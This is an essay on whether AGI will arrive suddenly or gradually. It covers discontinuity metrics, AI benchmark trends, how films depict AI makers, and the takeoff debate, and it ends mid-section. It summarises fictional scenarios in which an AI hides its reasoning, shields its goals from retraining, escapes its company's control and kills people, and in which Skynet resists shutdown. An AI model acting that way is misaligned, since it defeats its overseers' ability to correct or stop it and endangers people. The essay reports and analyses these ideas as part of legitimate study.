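# Sudden breakthrough or gradual progress: how artificial general intelligence is expected to arrive

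## What "sudden" and "gradual" mean, and how a jump is measured

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do, or learn to do, roughly the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. People disagree about whether it will arrive suddenly or gradually. In the sudden scenario, a single program crosses some threshold, perhaps by learning to improve its own design, and within days or weeks it can outthink everyone alive. In the gradual scenario, many laboratories improve their systems step by step, each generation takes over a little more of what people do, and there is no agreed date on which AGI arrived.

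That is a working definition of AGI, and people dispute it. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, for instance, takes AGI to mean AI that could replace most workers, or at least most remote workers. A system might meet one of these definitions years before the other.

"Sudden" causes more trouble, because people use it to answer at least four questions:

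1. Does progress on some metric (the quantity in which one measures it, such as a chess rating or a test score) jump above its past trend?
2. How much calendar time does the change take?
3. How few people make it?
4. How surprised is the public?

A technology can arrive suddenly in some senses and not in others, as the atomic bomb did. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a survey of past technologies by a research group that studies the future of AI, puts the bomb about 7,000 years ahead of the earlier trend in energy released per weight of explosive. Yet the wartime project that built it was one of the largest engineering efforts of its time, taking roughly three years and employing more than a hundred thousand people. Almost everyone outside the project learned of the bomb in August 1945, after it had destroyed a city, but the scientists inside had been expecting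 it for years.

How much time governments would have to react depends mostly on how long progress takes, since smooth progress over six months would leave them little more time than a jump would. Jumps matter more for whether one company or state could pull decisively ahead of all the others. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* says that such a lead arguably requires a large jump.

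### The size of a jump, in years

AI Impacts calls a jump of this kind a discontinuity: an advance that pushes a metric well above the value one would expect by extrapolating past progress. The group expresses its size in years of earlier progress:

> size in years = (new value − value predicted by the trend) ÷ yearly progress

Suppose the rating of the best chess program has risen by 50 points a year, and the trend predicts 2600 for this year. If a new program reaches 2800, it is 200 points above the prediction. At 50 points a year, the trend would have taken another four years to reach that rating, so the jump is four years.

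AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives an example of a metric that stood at 600 five years ago, had been gaining two units a year, and now reaches 800. The trend predicts 610 by now, so the jump is measured from 610 rather than 600. It is 190 units, or 95 years of progress at the earlier rate. By this measure, a field that stands still for a century and then makes the century's expected progress in one afternoon has had no discontinuity, even though anyone watching would call the change sudden.

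AI Impacts records only jumps of ten years or more, and calls those of a hundred years or more large. A researcher also judges whether each jump departs clearly from an established trend or only from a guess based on sparse, noisy data, and the group labels the clear departures "robust". The invented chess program would not qualify for recording, and neither did any real program on the rating list the group checked. Ten years seems a reasonable threshold for ships and bridges, whose records go back centuries, but it is a high one for AI, since the first GPT model did not exist ten years ago. A jump of two or three years could still matter a great deal, but AI Impacts would not record it.

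The formula also fails for anything wholly new. Under any definition precise enough to let us count AGI systems, their number goes from zero to one on some day. Yearly progress before that day was zero, so the jump is infinite. AI Impacts reasonably excludes such cases, because the first scooter of any brand is also an infinite jump in the number of scooters of that brand. Someone who expects AGI to arrive with a jump makes a substantial claim only if they name a metric that was already changing beforehand, such as the share of paid work that machines can do.

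### Fast growth is not a jump

A quantity that doubles every six months goes from 1 to 2, 4, 8 and 16 in two years. This growth is very fast, but every value falls exactly on the trend, so the discontinuity is zero. For exponential trends like this, the formula uses the number of doublings instead of the raw values. A system that reached 64 after two years, when the trend predicts 16, would be two doublings, or one year, ahead.

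One well-known AI metric behaves this way. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates each model's "time horizon", the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human programmer, that the model can complete about half the time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists time horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR first estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months, growing about 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons* reports that it doubled about every 3.5 months for models released in 2024 and 2025, growing roughly tenfold a year. A model that falls on either trend line is not a discontinuity, even if its abilities are startling.

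METR's 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 was double its estimate for the previous leader, which OpenAI had released two months before. That puts Opus 4.6 a month and a half early on the 3.5-month doubling trend, or five months early on the seven-month trend. But METR's confidence interval for the model runs from 5 hours to 66. With the earlier model's figure fixed at 6 hours, that interval corresponds to anything from about three months late to ten months early on the faster trend. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artifact, and the jump can't be called robust in AI Impacts' terms.

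The essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* uses the phrase "continuous, but fast" for growth that follows a single steep curve. Its example is world economic output over the last 10,000 years. One can fit a single accelerating curve through the whole record and call the growth continuous, but on the scale of millennia the industrial revolution seems to appear suddenly. An intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which improved AI improves AI even faster, is hard to classify for the same reason. AI Impacts notes that it would not strictly be a discontinuity, since each step would be only a little quicker than the last, though it could look much like one from the outside.

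A trend can also speed up without a sudden jump. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the stage in which a language model learns to predict text, and the loss is its prediction error on text it has not seen, so lower is better. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is about seven times as fast, but there was no single large drop.

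Writers disagree on whether an abrupt change in the rate of progress also counts as a discontinuity. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* counts it as one. AI Impacts looks for jumps at individual points and starts a new trend only at the third point of a faster period. The first model or two after progress speeds up can therefore count as jumps, while later models that improve just as quickly do not.

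### How the metric and the trend line make or remove a jump

The atomic bomb was 7,000 years ahead of the previous trend in energy per weight. It was not clearly an advance in cost-effectiveness, though AI Impacts considers the evidence on cost weak. The bomb was therefore a huge advance for an air force that cared about what a single plane could carry, but it might have been a small one for someone who cared mainly about cost.

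Jumps seem to be more common in metrics that track a single feature of a product than in metrics that track how well it does its main job. AI Impacts sorted its historical trends by what they measured. The 16 that tracked a feature, such as the size of the largest ship, had an average of 4.6 jumps each, while the six that tracked how well a product did its main job had an average of 0.3. The group had looked for trends likely to contain jumps, so neither figure holds for technology in general, but the gap between them is a reason to be cautious about single-feature metrics.

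Two measures of the same language models can disagree just as badly. After pretraining, developers put a model through reinforcement learning, which trains it to solve problems and carry out tasks, and as Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out, pretraining loss does not depend on that second stage. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on Kaplan's post, gives figures for OpenAI's models on both loss and a broad capability index that Anthropic uses internally:

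| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Between GPT-4o and o1, the index rises by 15.5 points while the loss does not change. GPT-4.5 is 12 points behind o3 on the index, even though its lead on loss equals more than a year of progress at the old rate of 0.022 a year.

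A small improvement on one metric can also bring a large jump on another. According to OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company had been giving its models open problems in mathematics for more than a year when it moved to a model with a loss of about 0.76 and groundbreaking results began to come out one after another. Earlier models had already brought the loss below 0.8. *Perplexity and Intelligence* acknowledges that nobody could have predicted from the loss curve that this would happen at 0.76.

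Combining many tests into one index helps only partly, because the index has no natural unit. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares the widely used Epoch Capabilities Index to IQ: the step from 115 to 130 need not be the same amount of extra intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. Modelling assumptions set the spacing between scores, and a different spacing could turn a bend in the trend into a straight line. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tried to guard against this by comparing four metrics. Three showed acceleration, best described as a one-off jump plus a slope two to three times steeper for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The fourth, based on coding tasks with only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI adds that the three accelerating metrics rely heavily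 on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and developers have concentrated their training. The results are therefore stronger evidence of acceleration at checkable tasks than of acceleration in AI generally.

Even for a single metric, the size of a jump depends on the trend line it is measured against. AI Impacts normally extrapolates along a straight line or an exponential. On that basis, the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships made eleven jumps of between ten and a hundred years from 1637 to 1876. The same data also fit a hyperbola, a curve that steepens until it is nearly vertical, and measured against that curve there are no jumps of more than ten years. The *Great Eastern*, a giant civilian steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of the exponential trend but only 11 or 13 years ahead of the hyperbolic one.

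The choice of baseline period matters too, and it makes the sevenfold acceleration in OpenAI's loss look less solid. The baseline is 2022 to 2025, and the loss barely moved for most of that period. Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes how little separates GPT-4 from GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests, as a mundane default explanation, that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and that two years of ordinary research then produced results all at once. If so, part of the recent steep drop is delayed progress. A straight line from GPT-3.5, at about 0.99 in 2022, to the 0.76 of 2026 falls by 0.05 or 0.06 a year, and the recent pace is still about three times that average.

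### One system learning, or the best systems over the years

"AI progress" can refer to the improvement of a single system during training or to the improvement of the field's best systems over the years. A chess program that learns by playing against itself starts with random moves, and a few days later it may beat every earlier program. That rapid climb is nearly irrelevant to whether the field jumped. If the program finishes with a rating of 2600 in the year for which the trend predicts 2600, chess programming has advanced no faster than expected.

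The other curve connects the best finished systems in order of release. Epoch AI's default method keeps only models that score strictly higher than everything released before them. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for about a year, and that the top model has changed 17 times since February 2024, with a median lead of about seven weeks. Discontinuities, as AI Impacts uses the term, are measured on this second curve. The training curve is more relevant to calendar time and surprise, because a system could in principle pass through the whole human range during one training run, without anyone ever using a version at human level.

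Measuring a jump also requires choosing which systems to include in the sequence. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* splits the industry's record by company. The best available models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, but that speedup came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models had a similar speedup only in late 2025. A chart of the whole industry does not distinguish between the two.

Whether progress looks like a jump can also depend on whether unreleased models are counted. When METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, it plotted internal models alongside public ones. Zvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, from the public models alone, one could argue for a single step at Anthropic's Mythos model and no other change in the rate of progress. With the internal models included, that account fails and progress appears to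 accelerate. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the chart several ways and found that a jump at Mythos also fits quite well if the slope afterwards rises to 1.63 times its earlier value. dprkay also suspects that two of the internal points are snapshots of models already on the chart, taken at other stages of training. Those points are 1.6 to 1.7 index points from their public counterparts, or about three weeks of progress at 29 points a year.

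## How films and novels show the making of a thinking machine

Thinking machines in fiction usually have a named maker, and a few have a stated date of creation. Their stories show how few people build the machine, how long the work takes and how surprised everyone else is. They don't give a metric and its past trend, so they can't show a discontinuity as AI Impacts defines it.

### A count of AI makers on screen

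In *Who Makes AI?*, Cave, Dihal and colleagues (2023) made the first large count of who builds AI in films. They started with 1,413 films that had earned high revenues or won prizes, and found AI in 142 of them, released between 1920 and 2020. In 86 of those they could identify at least one maker, and they counted 116 makers in all, including some aliens, robots and whole corporations.

The researchers classified 38 of the makers (33%) as geniuses and 14 as child prodigies. A corporation made the AI in 32 of the films, and in 10 of those no individual scientist was in charge. The military made the AI in 10 films.

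The genius is therefore common on screen, but not the rule. The categories also overlap, since Nathan Bateman in *Ex Machina* is both a genius and the head of a corporation. The University of Cambridge's *Cinema has helped 'entrench' gender inequality in AI*, which announced the study, reports the researchers' argument that films such as *Iron Man* and *Ex Machina* promote the idea that AI is the product of lone male geniuses. That describes those two films better than the 86 as a group. The average of 1.3 makers per film does suggest that most of the films show only one, though the true average is higher if the researchers counted a recurring character, such as Iron Man's Tony Stark, only once.

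These figures come from a study about gender. The journal version, *Who makes AI?*, states the hypothesis that influential films underrepresent women among AI researchers, and the count supported it, with nine women among the 116 makers. The study did not measure whether the AI arrived suddenly, and a genius backed by a corporation may have a large staff off screen, so only the individual stories show how the machine gets made.

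### The inventor

Stories about solitary inventors are much older than the computer. *Frankenstein 2.0*, a study of bioengineers in science fiction films, describes a widespread image of scientists working "alone and in isolated laboratories" and traces it to medieval alchemists. In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), Victor Frankenstein reads the alchemists as a boy. As a student he spends nearly two years assembling a creature in a room at the top of his lodgings, without making a cruder one first, and brings it to life one November night. He tells nobody about the work, and goes to a magistrate only after the creature has killed his brother, his closest friend and his wife.

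Fritz Lang's *Metropolis* (1927) replaces the creature with a robot. *From Mary Shelley to Netflix* describes its inventor, Rotwang, as bearing "the likeness of the archetypal mad scientist". He has built a single metal figure in his house, with no sign of an earlier version. When he shows it to Joh Fredersen, the city's ruler, he asks for another 24 hours to make it indistinguishable from a human. Fredersen has him give it the face of Maria, a woman the workers trust. The workers follow it and discover that it is a robot only when they burn it at the stake and the metal shows through.

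Tony Stark, the hero of *Iron Man* (2008), has the same gifts and far more money. Cave and colleagues list some of his feats: a circuit board at four, an engine at six, a degree from MIT at 17 and, later in the series, a solution to time travel in one night. His AI assistant, JARVIS, already runs his house when the first film begins, and no scene shows him building it. *Avengers: Age of Ultron* (2015) does show an AI being created. Stark and one colleague, Bruce Banner, spend a few days trying to build a defence system out of an alien intelligence found inside a captured sceptre. All their attempts seem to fail, but the system wakes while they are at a party upstairs and attacks them the same evening.

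The inventor in *Ex Machina* (2014) works by small steps, although the film looks like another story of this kind. Nathan Bateman, founder of the search company Blue Book, lives in a remote house, where he has built Ava, a robot with a woman's face. He brings in Caleb, one of his programmers, to judge whether she is conscious. In Scraps from the Loft's transcript of the film, *Ex Machina (2014)*, Caleb asks Nathan why he made her. Nathan replies that strong AI has been inevitable for decades and that Ava is "part of a continuum". He talks of "Version 9.6 and so on", with each version a little better than the last, and Caleb later finds recordings of earlier robots.

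Nathan is a gradualist who thinks AGI arrives through many modest improvements, though he expects the model after Ava to be "the real breakthrough". On his first day at the house, Caleb learns only that Nathan has built an AI. He assumes there were prototypes, but he doesn't hear about the long series of versions, or the model to come, until late in his stay. The public never learns of them, since the film ends with Ava disappearing into a crowd. Ava is therefore a complete surprise to everyone except Nathan, who built her as the latest in a long series.

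Nathan also depends on far more people than the film shows. To teach his robots facial expressions, he secretly switched on the cameras and microphones of the world's phones and routed the data through Blue Book, which handles 94% of all internet searches. A company of that size must have thousands of employees, but Caleb is the only one who appears. Nathan mentions the workmen who installed the generators only to joke that he had them all killed afterwards.

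### The date

HAL 9000, the computer that runs a spaceship bound for Jupiter in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), has the best-known birthday in the genre. It became operational on 12 January 1992 (1997 in Arthur C. Clarke's novel). HAL mentions the date while an astronaut is pulling out its memory modules one at a time.

Nothing remarkable seems to have happened on that day. HAL was the third machine of its type to come out of a plant in Urbana, Illinois, and a twin works for mission control on Earth. By the time the voyage begins, HAL has been running for years and the astronauts treat it as a reliable colleague. No inventor appears in the film, although Clarke's sequel, *2010: Odyssey Two*, introduces one. The crew is surprised when HAL's behaviour changes, and a machine that everyone trusts makes a mistake and then starts killing them. *2001* is about a mature technology failing, and it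 shows almost nothing of how that technology arrived.

In *The Terminator* (1984), a soldier from the future recalls only that Skynet, a military defence AI, "got smart" and decided in a microsecond to exterminate humanity. *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991) adds a timetable. Miles Dyson, an engineer at Cyberdyne Systems, is months away from completing a revolutionary processor. Within three years Cyberdyne becomes the largest supplier of computers to the US military, and its systems fly stealth bombers without crews or errors. Skynet goes online on 4 August 1997, learns rapidly, and becomes self-aware at 2:14 in the morning on 29 August. When its operators panic and try to shut it down, it starts a nuclear war.

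Anyone following the bombers would therefore have had up to three years of warning, and the operators had 25 days between the switch-on and the catastrophe. The film can give an exact minute because it ties everything to self-awareness, which it treats as a property that a machine either has or lacks. Skill at flying bombers comes in degrees, so nobody could say exactly when a machine acquired it.

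Dyson's processor in *Terminator 2* is a real jump in ability, but he is copying a chip from the wreck of the first Terminator, a machine sent from the future. As with the sceptre in *Age of Ultron*, the film explains the jump with technology from outside human research.

The plot of *Terminator 2* also requires Dyson to be indispensable, since the heroes expect to prevent the war by destroying his work. Later films abandon this idea. In *Terminator 3* (2003), another developer builds Skynet from Cyberdyne's patents, and in *Terminator: Dark Fate* (2019), Skynet never exists but a different AI, Legion, starts a war. The studio presumably wanted more sequels, so the change may not reflect the writers' views about technology. Still, the later films come close to the view that if one group doesn't build the machine, another will.

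*Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) had already shown a large organisation building a machine that awakens instantly. The US government builds Colossus, a supercomputer inside the Rocky Mountains, to control its nuclear weapons. The film shows no earlier version. Almost as soon as the President has announced the machine, it reports that another system exists, and the Soviet Union then reveals its own computer, Guardian. Once connected, the two machines start with simple multiplication and soon reach mathematics that no human can follow. Their operators notice immediately, but the machines already control the missiles. The public hears cover stories about a failed test and a meteorite until Colossus announces in a worldwide broadcast that it has taken control.

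Two rival states thus reach the same result at almost the same time, which makes Colossus hard to call one man's invention. The film still centres on the chief designer, Charles Forbin. An essay in The Conversation (2024), based on a study of more than 50 AI films, describes Colossus as a reflection of its inventor's "arrogant overreaching ambition".

### Products, pets and companies

Spike Jonze's *Her* (2013) has no inventor among its characters. Theodore, a lonely man who writes letters for other people, sees an advertisement for the first artificially intelligent operating system and buys a copy, which takes a few minutes to install. The system reads a book of baby names in two hundredths of a second and names itself Samantha. Everyone learns about this AI on the day it goes on sale, and most people seem pleased with it. The company that makes it hardly appears, and the film shows none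 of the research behind it.

In *Her*, the rapid change comes after the launch. Within what seem to be months, Samantha is talking with 8,316 people at once and is in love with 641 of them, and Theodore has no idea how much she has changed until she tells him. The operating systems write themselves an upgrade that lets them run without physical hardware, and they leave together. The film therefore shows a rapid takeoff, in which AI goes quickly from roughly human level to far beyond it, but the takeoff begins with a product already in ordinary use.

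In Ted Chiang's novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010), educating a thinking machine is the slow part of making one. A company called Blue Gamma breeds "digients", software creatures that live in a virtual world, and sells them as pets. It hires Ana, a former zookeeper, to teach them to speak and behave. The company later fails, and most customers lose interest, but a few owns go on raising their digients for years, at growing expense, as the virtual world goes out of date. The digients become cleverer and more independent, but the story never shows a single moment when they become persons. Ana comes to believe that teaching a digient the common sense a person gains in twenty years of living takes just as long.

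Chiang gets this result by assuming that a digital mind has to learn from experience at about the speed a child does. Developers of language models avoided this by training on text people had already written. The novella is more convincing when it shows that raising a mind in public, over years, gives everyone time to get used to it and even bored with it.

Several films of 2025 and 2026 feature AI companies, and they too give different pictures. In *Mountainhead* (2025), the owner of a social network releases tools for making fake videos, and riots spread around the world while he and three other rich men argue in a mountain lodge. The harm comes from the number of people using an ordinary product, not from a machine becoming conscious. In *Tron: Ares* (2025), two rival corporations race for the same technology. In *M3GAN 2.0* (2025), a defence contractor builds a military robot from stolen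 plans for the killer doll of the first film, so the inventor loses control of her work. Luca Guadagnino's *Artificial* dramatises the days in November 2023 when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and then took him back.

The older picture still appears in *Good Luck, Have Fun, Don't Die*, which reached American cinemas in 2026. In the film, a man from the future has one night to deal with a rogue AI that a boy is building at home.

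### Two scenarios written as warnings

Some people who study AI risk have written their own stories, which pay more attention to how the machine gets built. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute include one in the middle of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book arguing that superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human at almost all intellectual work, would kill everyone. *AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, tells its story month by month. In both stories, a fictional company builds the machine instead of an inventor, and the public sees the important system late.

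Yudkowsky and Soares center their story of artificial general intelligence's arrival on a single run. A company called Galvanic has a new model, Sable, that can work on a problem across many chips at once and does much of its reasoning in a form humans can't read. Galvanic runs it on 200,000 chips for 16 hours to work on famous mathematical problems. During the run, Sable concludes that it would do better with more resources and without supervision, and it finds ways to protect that conclusion from later training. Nobody at Galvanic notices. The company then releases Sable to customers as a normal product. Sable copies itself out of the company's control and gathers money and human helpers. Eventually it releases an engineered disease, and people don't know who made it.

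Sable is not vastly superhuman when the run ends. It holds off on building a smarter successor at first because it can't be sure the successor would share its goals. The decisive change in the story is in what Sable intends to do, and that happens in one night, while its power takes far longer to grow.

In *AI 2027*, superintelligence arrives through a series of models rather than in a single night. A company called OpenBrain builds the models, and each one helps to build the next. Agent-1 makes the company's progress on algorithms about 50% faster. Agent-3, in March 2027, is better at coding than any human, and Agent-4, in September, makes that progress about 50 times as fast as humans could alone. Superintelligence follows within months. This is the "continuous, but fast" growth described in the previous section, because every model builds on the last and the whole sequence takes about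 two years.

In *AI 2027*, several dates could count as the arrival of AGI. OpenBrain announces AGI in July 2027, when it releases a cheaper version of Agent-3, but by then it has had the full model for months. In October, a whistleblower tells the press that Agent-4 may be working against the company. The story then splits into two endings, depending on whether a small committee decides to keep using Agent-4. The committee makes this decision in the middle of the process, when the AI is already running much of the research.

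The stories are staged differently partly because they have different purposes. Yudkowsky and Soares offer theirs as one illustration of how an AI might win, and their argument doesn't depend on the details. Kokotajlo and colleagues extrapolated trends and dated the results by month, so anyone can check their story against events. Like *Colossus*, neither story is evidence about how AGI will arrive. But both show that a story can be frightening without a lone genius, and *AI 2027* shows that it can also be frightening without a breakthrough on a single day.

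### Why drama favours one maker and one day

A single maker suits a film because characters need motives, and one person's wish is easier to show than the funding of a research program. In 19 of the films that Cave and colleagues examined, a man builds a humanlike AI to satisfy a personal desire, such as replacing someone he has lost or creating an ideal lover. In *Metropolis*, Rotwang first built his robot to replace a dead woman he had loved. Having only one maker also helps if the machine is to mirror its maker's faults, as Colossus mirrors Forbin's.

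Budgets also push films toward small casts. Alex Garland, who wrote and directed *Ex Machina*, explains in Scientific American's *The Inner Lives of Robots* that making the film at the intellectual level he wanted meant making it cheaply. Four main characters in one house cost less than a laboratory with hundreds of staff. The small cast also lets one character explain the technology to another, and so to the audience. Asked why the inventor runs a giant search company, Garland replied, "where else would this guy come from?" He had noticed that large technology companies were buying up the interesting AI firms. The film therefore gives its inventor a large company's money and data, which make the story plausible, but leaves out the workforce.

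One person involved in financing the film did find it hard to believe that someone could gather data through people's phones. Garland was baffled that anyone would accept the walking, talking robot and object to that. So at least one reader of the script had no trouble believing that a single man could build a mind in his house.

A date gives the plot a deadline. The audience knows from Rotwang's 24 hours or Skynet's August morning how long there is to act, while a technology that improves a little every month sets no deadline. A threshold also lets the writer say "It became self-aware" instead of explaining how the machine came to be able to do so much.

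### Does fiction shape what people expect?

Yann LeCun, an AI researcher, blames Hollywood for the idea that someone will find the secret of AGI and switch it on. *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, an interview study with 25 scholars in AI and related fields, found that they considered science fiction the most influential source of public perceptions of AI. They mentioned *The Terminator* most often and HAL second. The study did not survey the public, so these are only scholars' beliefs about what shapes public expectations.

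The Cambridge researchers cite a survey as evidence that on-screen characters influence viewers. In it, 63% of women working in science and technology named Dana Scully, the scientist in *The X-Files*, as a role model. This is weak evidence even about careers, because the women were looking back, the figure excludes women who never entered science, and 21st Century Fox, whose studio made the series, co-authored the survey. It is not evidence about whether viewers expect AI to arrive in a day. Stephen Cave, one of the researchers, also says in the University of Cambridge announcement that Elon Musk and others have deliberately modelled "genius" personas on characters like Iron Man. If so, a film has affected how some executives present themselves, and perhaps how much credit the public gives them for their employees' work. The announcement doesn't measure either effect.

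Journalists and companies use fiction as shorthand. *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (Musser, 2026) opens with the dates on which HAL and Skynet came to life, then adds 3 September 2026, when OpenAI released its Astra model and suggested that AGI might have arrived or be close. Musser then argues that no precise line exists. When OpenAI demonstrated a talking version of ChatGPT in May 2024, Sam Altman posted a single word, "her". Both men could count on readers to recognise the references, but recognising them does not mean that readers expect AGI to arrive on a particular date.

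A better documented case comes from government, though it concerns hacking. Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames* (1983), in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war, and asked his generals whether this could really happen. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan's *Dark Territory* (2016), he was told a week later that the problem was much worse than he thought. Reagan signed a directive on computer security the following year. The film clearly prompted his question, and officials then checked it against the facts. No comparable record connects a film to anyone's forecast of AGI. To show that fiction had made people expect a sudden arrival, researchers would at least have to ask people who had seen such films, and similar people who hadn't, whether they expect AGI to arrive suddenly or gradually.

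Researchers have also influenced films. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, advised Kubrick on the set of *2001*, at a time when many in the field expected machines like HAL within a few decades. Herbert Simon, another founder, had predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Garland got the idea for *Ex Machina* while reading a book by Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics, and then sent him the script to check. When a film matches a researcher's expectations, the filmmakers may have got their ideas from researchers.

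## The case for a sudden arrival

Kubrick also consulted I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. Good gave the classic argument for runaway AI in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), a few years before *2001* came out. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design a machine better than itself. An intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and people would never need to invent anything again. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century.

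"Unquestionably" goes too far. The argument shows that the machine could build a better successor, which could build a better one still, but it doesn't show that these steps would be quick. If each generation took twice as long to design as the one before, there would be no explosion.

Vernor Vinge (1993), a mathematician and science fiction writer, said in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030. He expected the runaway progress to be faster than any earlier technical revolution. The trigger might surprise even the researchers, whom he imagined protesting that they were "just tweaking some parameters". He also expected a gradual build-up before this sudden arrival, with automation taking over higher and higher-level jobs.

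In late 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued in a series of blog posts about whether a generally intelligent AI could improve itself very quickly, or "foom". Their book collecting the posts also includes a debate they held in person in 2011. Yudkowsky discussed the subject again in 2021 with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expected smoother progress. Yudkowsky gives three main arguments for a sudden arrival: AI may lack only a few insights, a modest change in the brain took humans far beyond chimpanzees, and AI that improves AI creates a feedback loop.

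### A few missing insights

Suppose general intelligence depends on 20 ideas and researchers have found 19. Those 19 may be enough to build programs that do well at the tasks they were trained on and badly at everything else. If the last idea lets a system apply what it has learned to unfamiliar subjects, whoever finds it gets a machine that improves at almost everything at once.

In a written exchange (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky argued that if a system needs 20 insights, a version with 19 of them need not have 95% of its intelligence. He compared this to the Wright brothers' prototypes, which weren't just slower versions of their Flyer. This example is weaker than it looks, since their 1902 glider already flew under full control and mainly lacked an engine. He also cited the Go program AlphaGo as a system with few new ideas that broke the trend in playing strength, though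 Christiano told him in a later discussion that he was overestimating the jump.

Yudkowsky adds that a small gain in ability can have a large effect if it crosses a threshold. An hour before the first nuclear reactor could sustain a chain reaction, it was close to doing so but useless as a source of power. Similarly, an AI that could hide 95% of its activity from its operators would have reason to wait, but might act once it could hide everything. Yudkowsky therefore expects world economic growth to stay near its usual rate until AI kills everyone. He thinks regulation and slow adoption will keep weaker systems from changing the economy much, and that a sufficiently capable AI could get around both.

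Hanson objects that useful knowledge comes in many small pieces. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he argued in the 2008 debate that various people improve various technologies over decades or centuries, and that each invention gives others something to build on, as gears led to steam engines and then to railways. On this view, competence consists of thousands of separate things that someone has to learn or invent, so nobody finds a master idea.

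The record of AI so far mostly supports Hanson. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance has fallen about threefold a year. It attributes this largely to many accumulated incremental changes rather than to a few breakthroughs like the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Yudkowsky could reply that this figure measures how much computing power systems need for what they can already do, and that a change in how widely they generalise might not follow the same gradual pattern.

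But progress since 2021 has made that reply harder to defend. Yudkowsky said then that GPT-3 had a "weirdly shallow kind of generality" and was less deeply general than a chimpanzee. He allowed that training on huge datasets had opened another route into some fields, and AI has since made much progress that way. Genewein and colleagues list examples, including a proof about the equations of fluid flow that mathematicians had sought for decades and the conversion of a 500,000-line program to another language in under two weeks. A deeper kind of generality may still be missing, but AI has become useful in many fields without it, which would be surprising if the last insight mattered most.

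### Humans and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky argues that AI developers might stumble on a modest design change with a large effect, like the one he thinks set humans apart from chimpanzees. The ancestors of the two species separated some six or seven million years ago. The human brain is about three times as large as the chimpanzee brain but has much the same parts. Yudkowsky says that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human "brain tech" but less than 10% of the human impact on the environment. Natural selection adds a few genes at a time, and it favored skills like chipping handaxes and outwitting other people. The resulting brain was also general enough to design a nuclear power station.

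*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) argues against a sudden arrival. A slightly worse version of something is easier to make than the thing itself, so someone will build a slightly worse AGI first. In reply to the chimpanzee argument, Christiano says that evolution produces continuous change in whatever it is optimising but can produce very rapid change in anything else. Chimpanzees are nearly useless at technology because evolution was not selecting them for it. AI developers will be trying to make their systems useful, so usefulness should improve more smoothly. This fits AI Impacts' finding that jumps were far more common in single features of a product than in how well it did its main job.

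Yudkowsky calls this an argument from ignorance. Evolution was optimising for something else, but it still reached a point where, as he puts it, "you move a bump and get a lump of capability out the other side". Developers could reach such a point too, whatever they were optimising for.

One commenter on *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)* suggests that simple changes probably made our ancestors much better at accumulating culture, and raises what seems to me the key question of whether human engineers would have overlooked them.

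If developers try every simple, powerful change as soon as it becomes possible, which evolution couldn't do, none will be left for somebody to stumble on later.

However, developers don't always optimise directly for what matters, and Christiano's own reasoning implies that an ability can improve suddenly when nobody is optimising for it directly. OpenAI's sudden run of mathematical results is an imperfect example, because developers also train their models on mathematics.

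People with brains like ours lived for hundreds of thousands of years before they built cities, and most of our lead over chimpanzees came from knowledge that accumulated over generations. An AI would not have to wait for this accumulation, since it can start with most of what people have written down. The comparison therefore shows that a small change in design can have enormous effects, but it gives little evidence of how quickly those effects would follow in AI.

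### AI that improves AI

Good's feedback loop needs no missing insight. The question is whether each round of improvement goes faster than the last. A simple equation makes this precise:

> dI/dt = c·I^a

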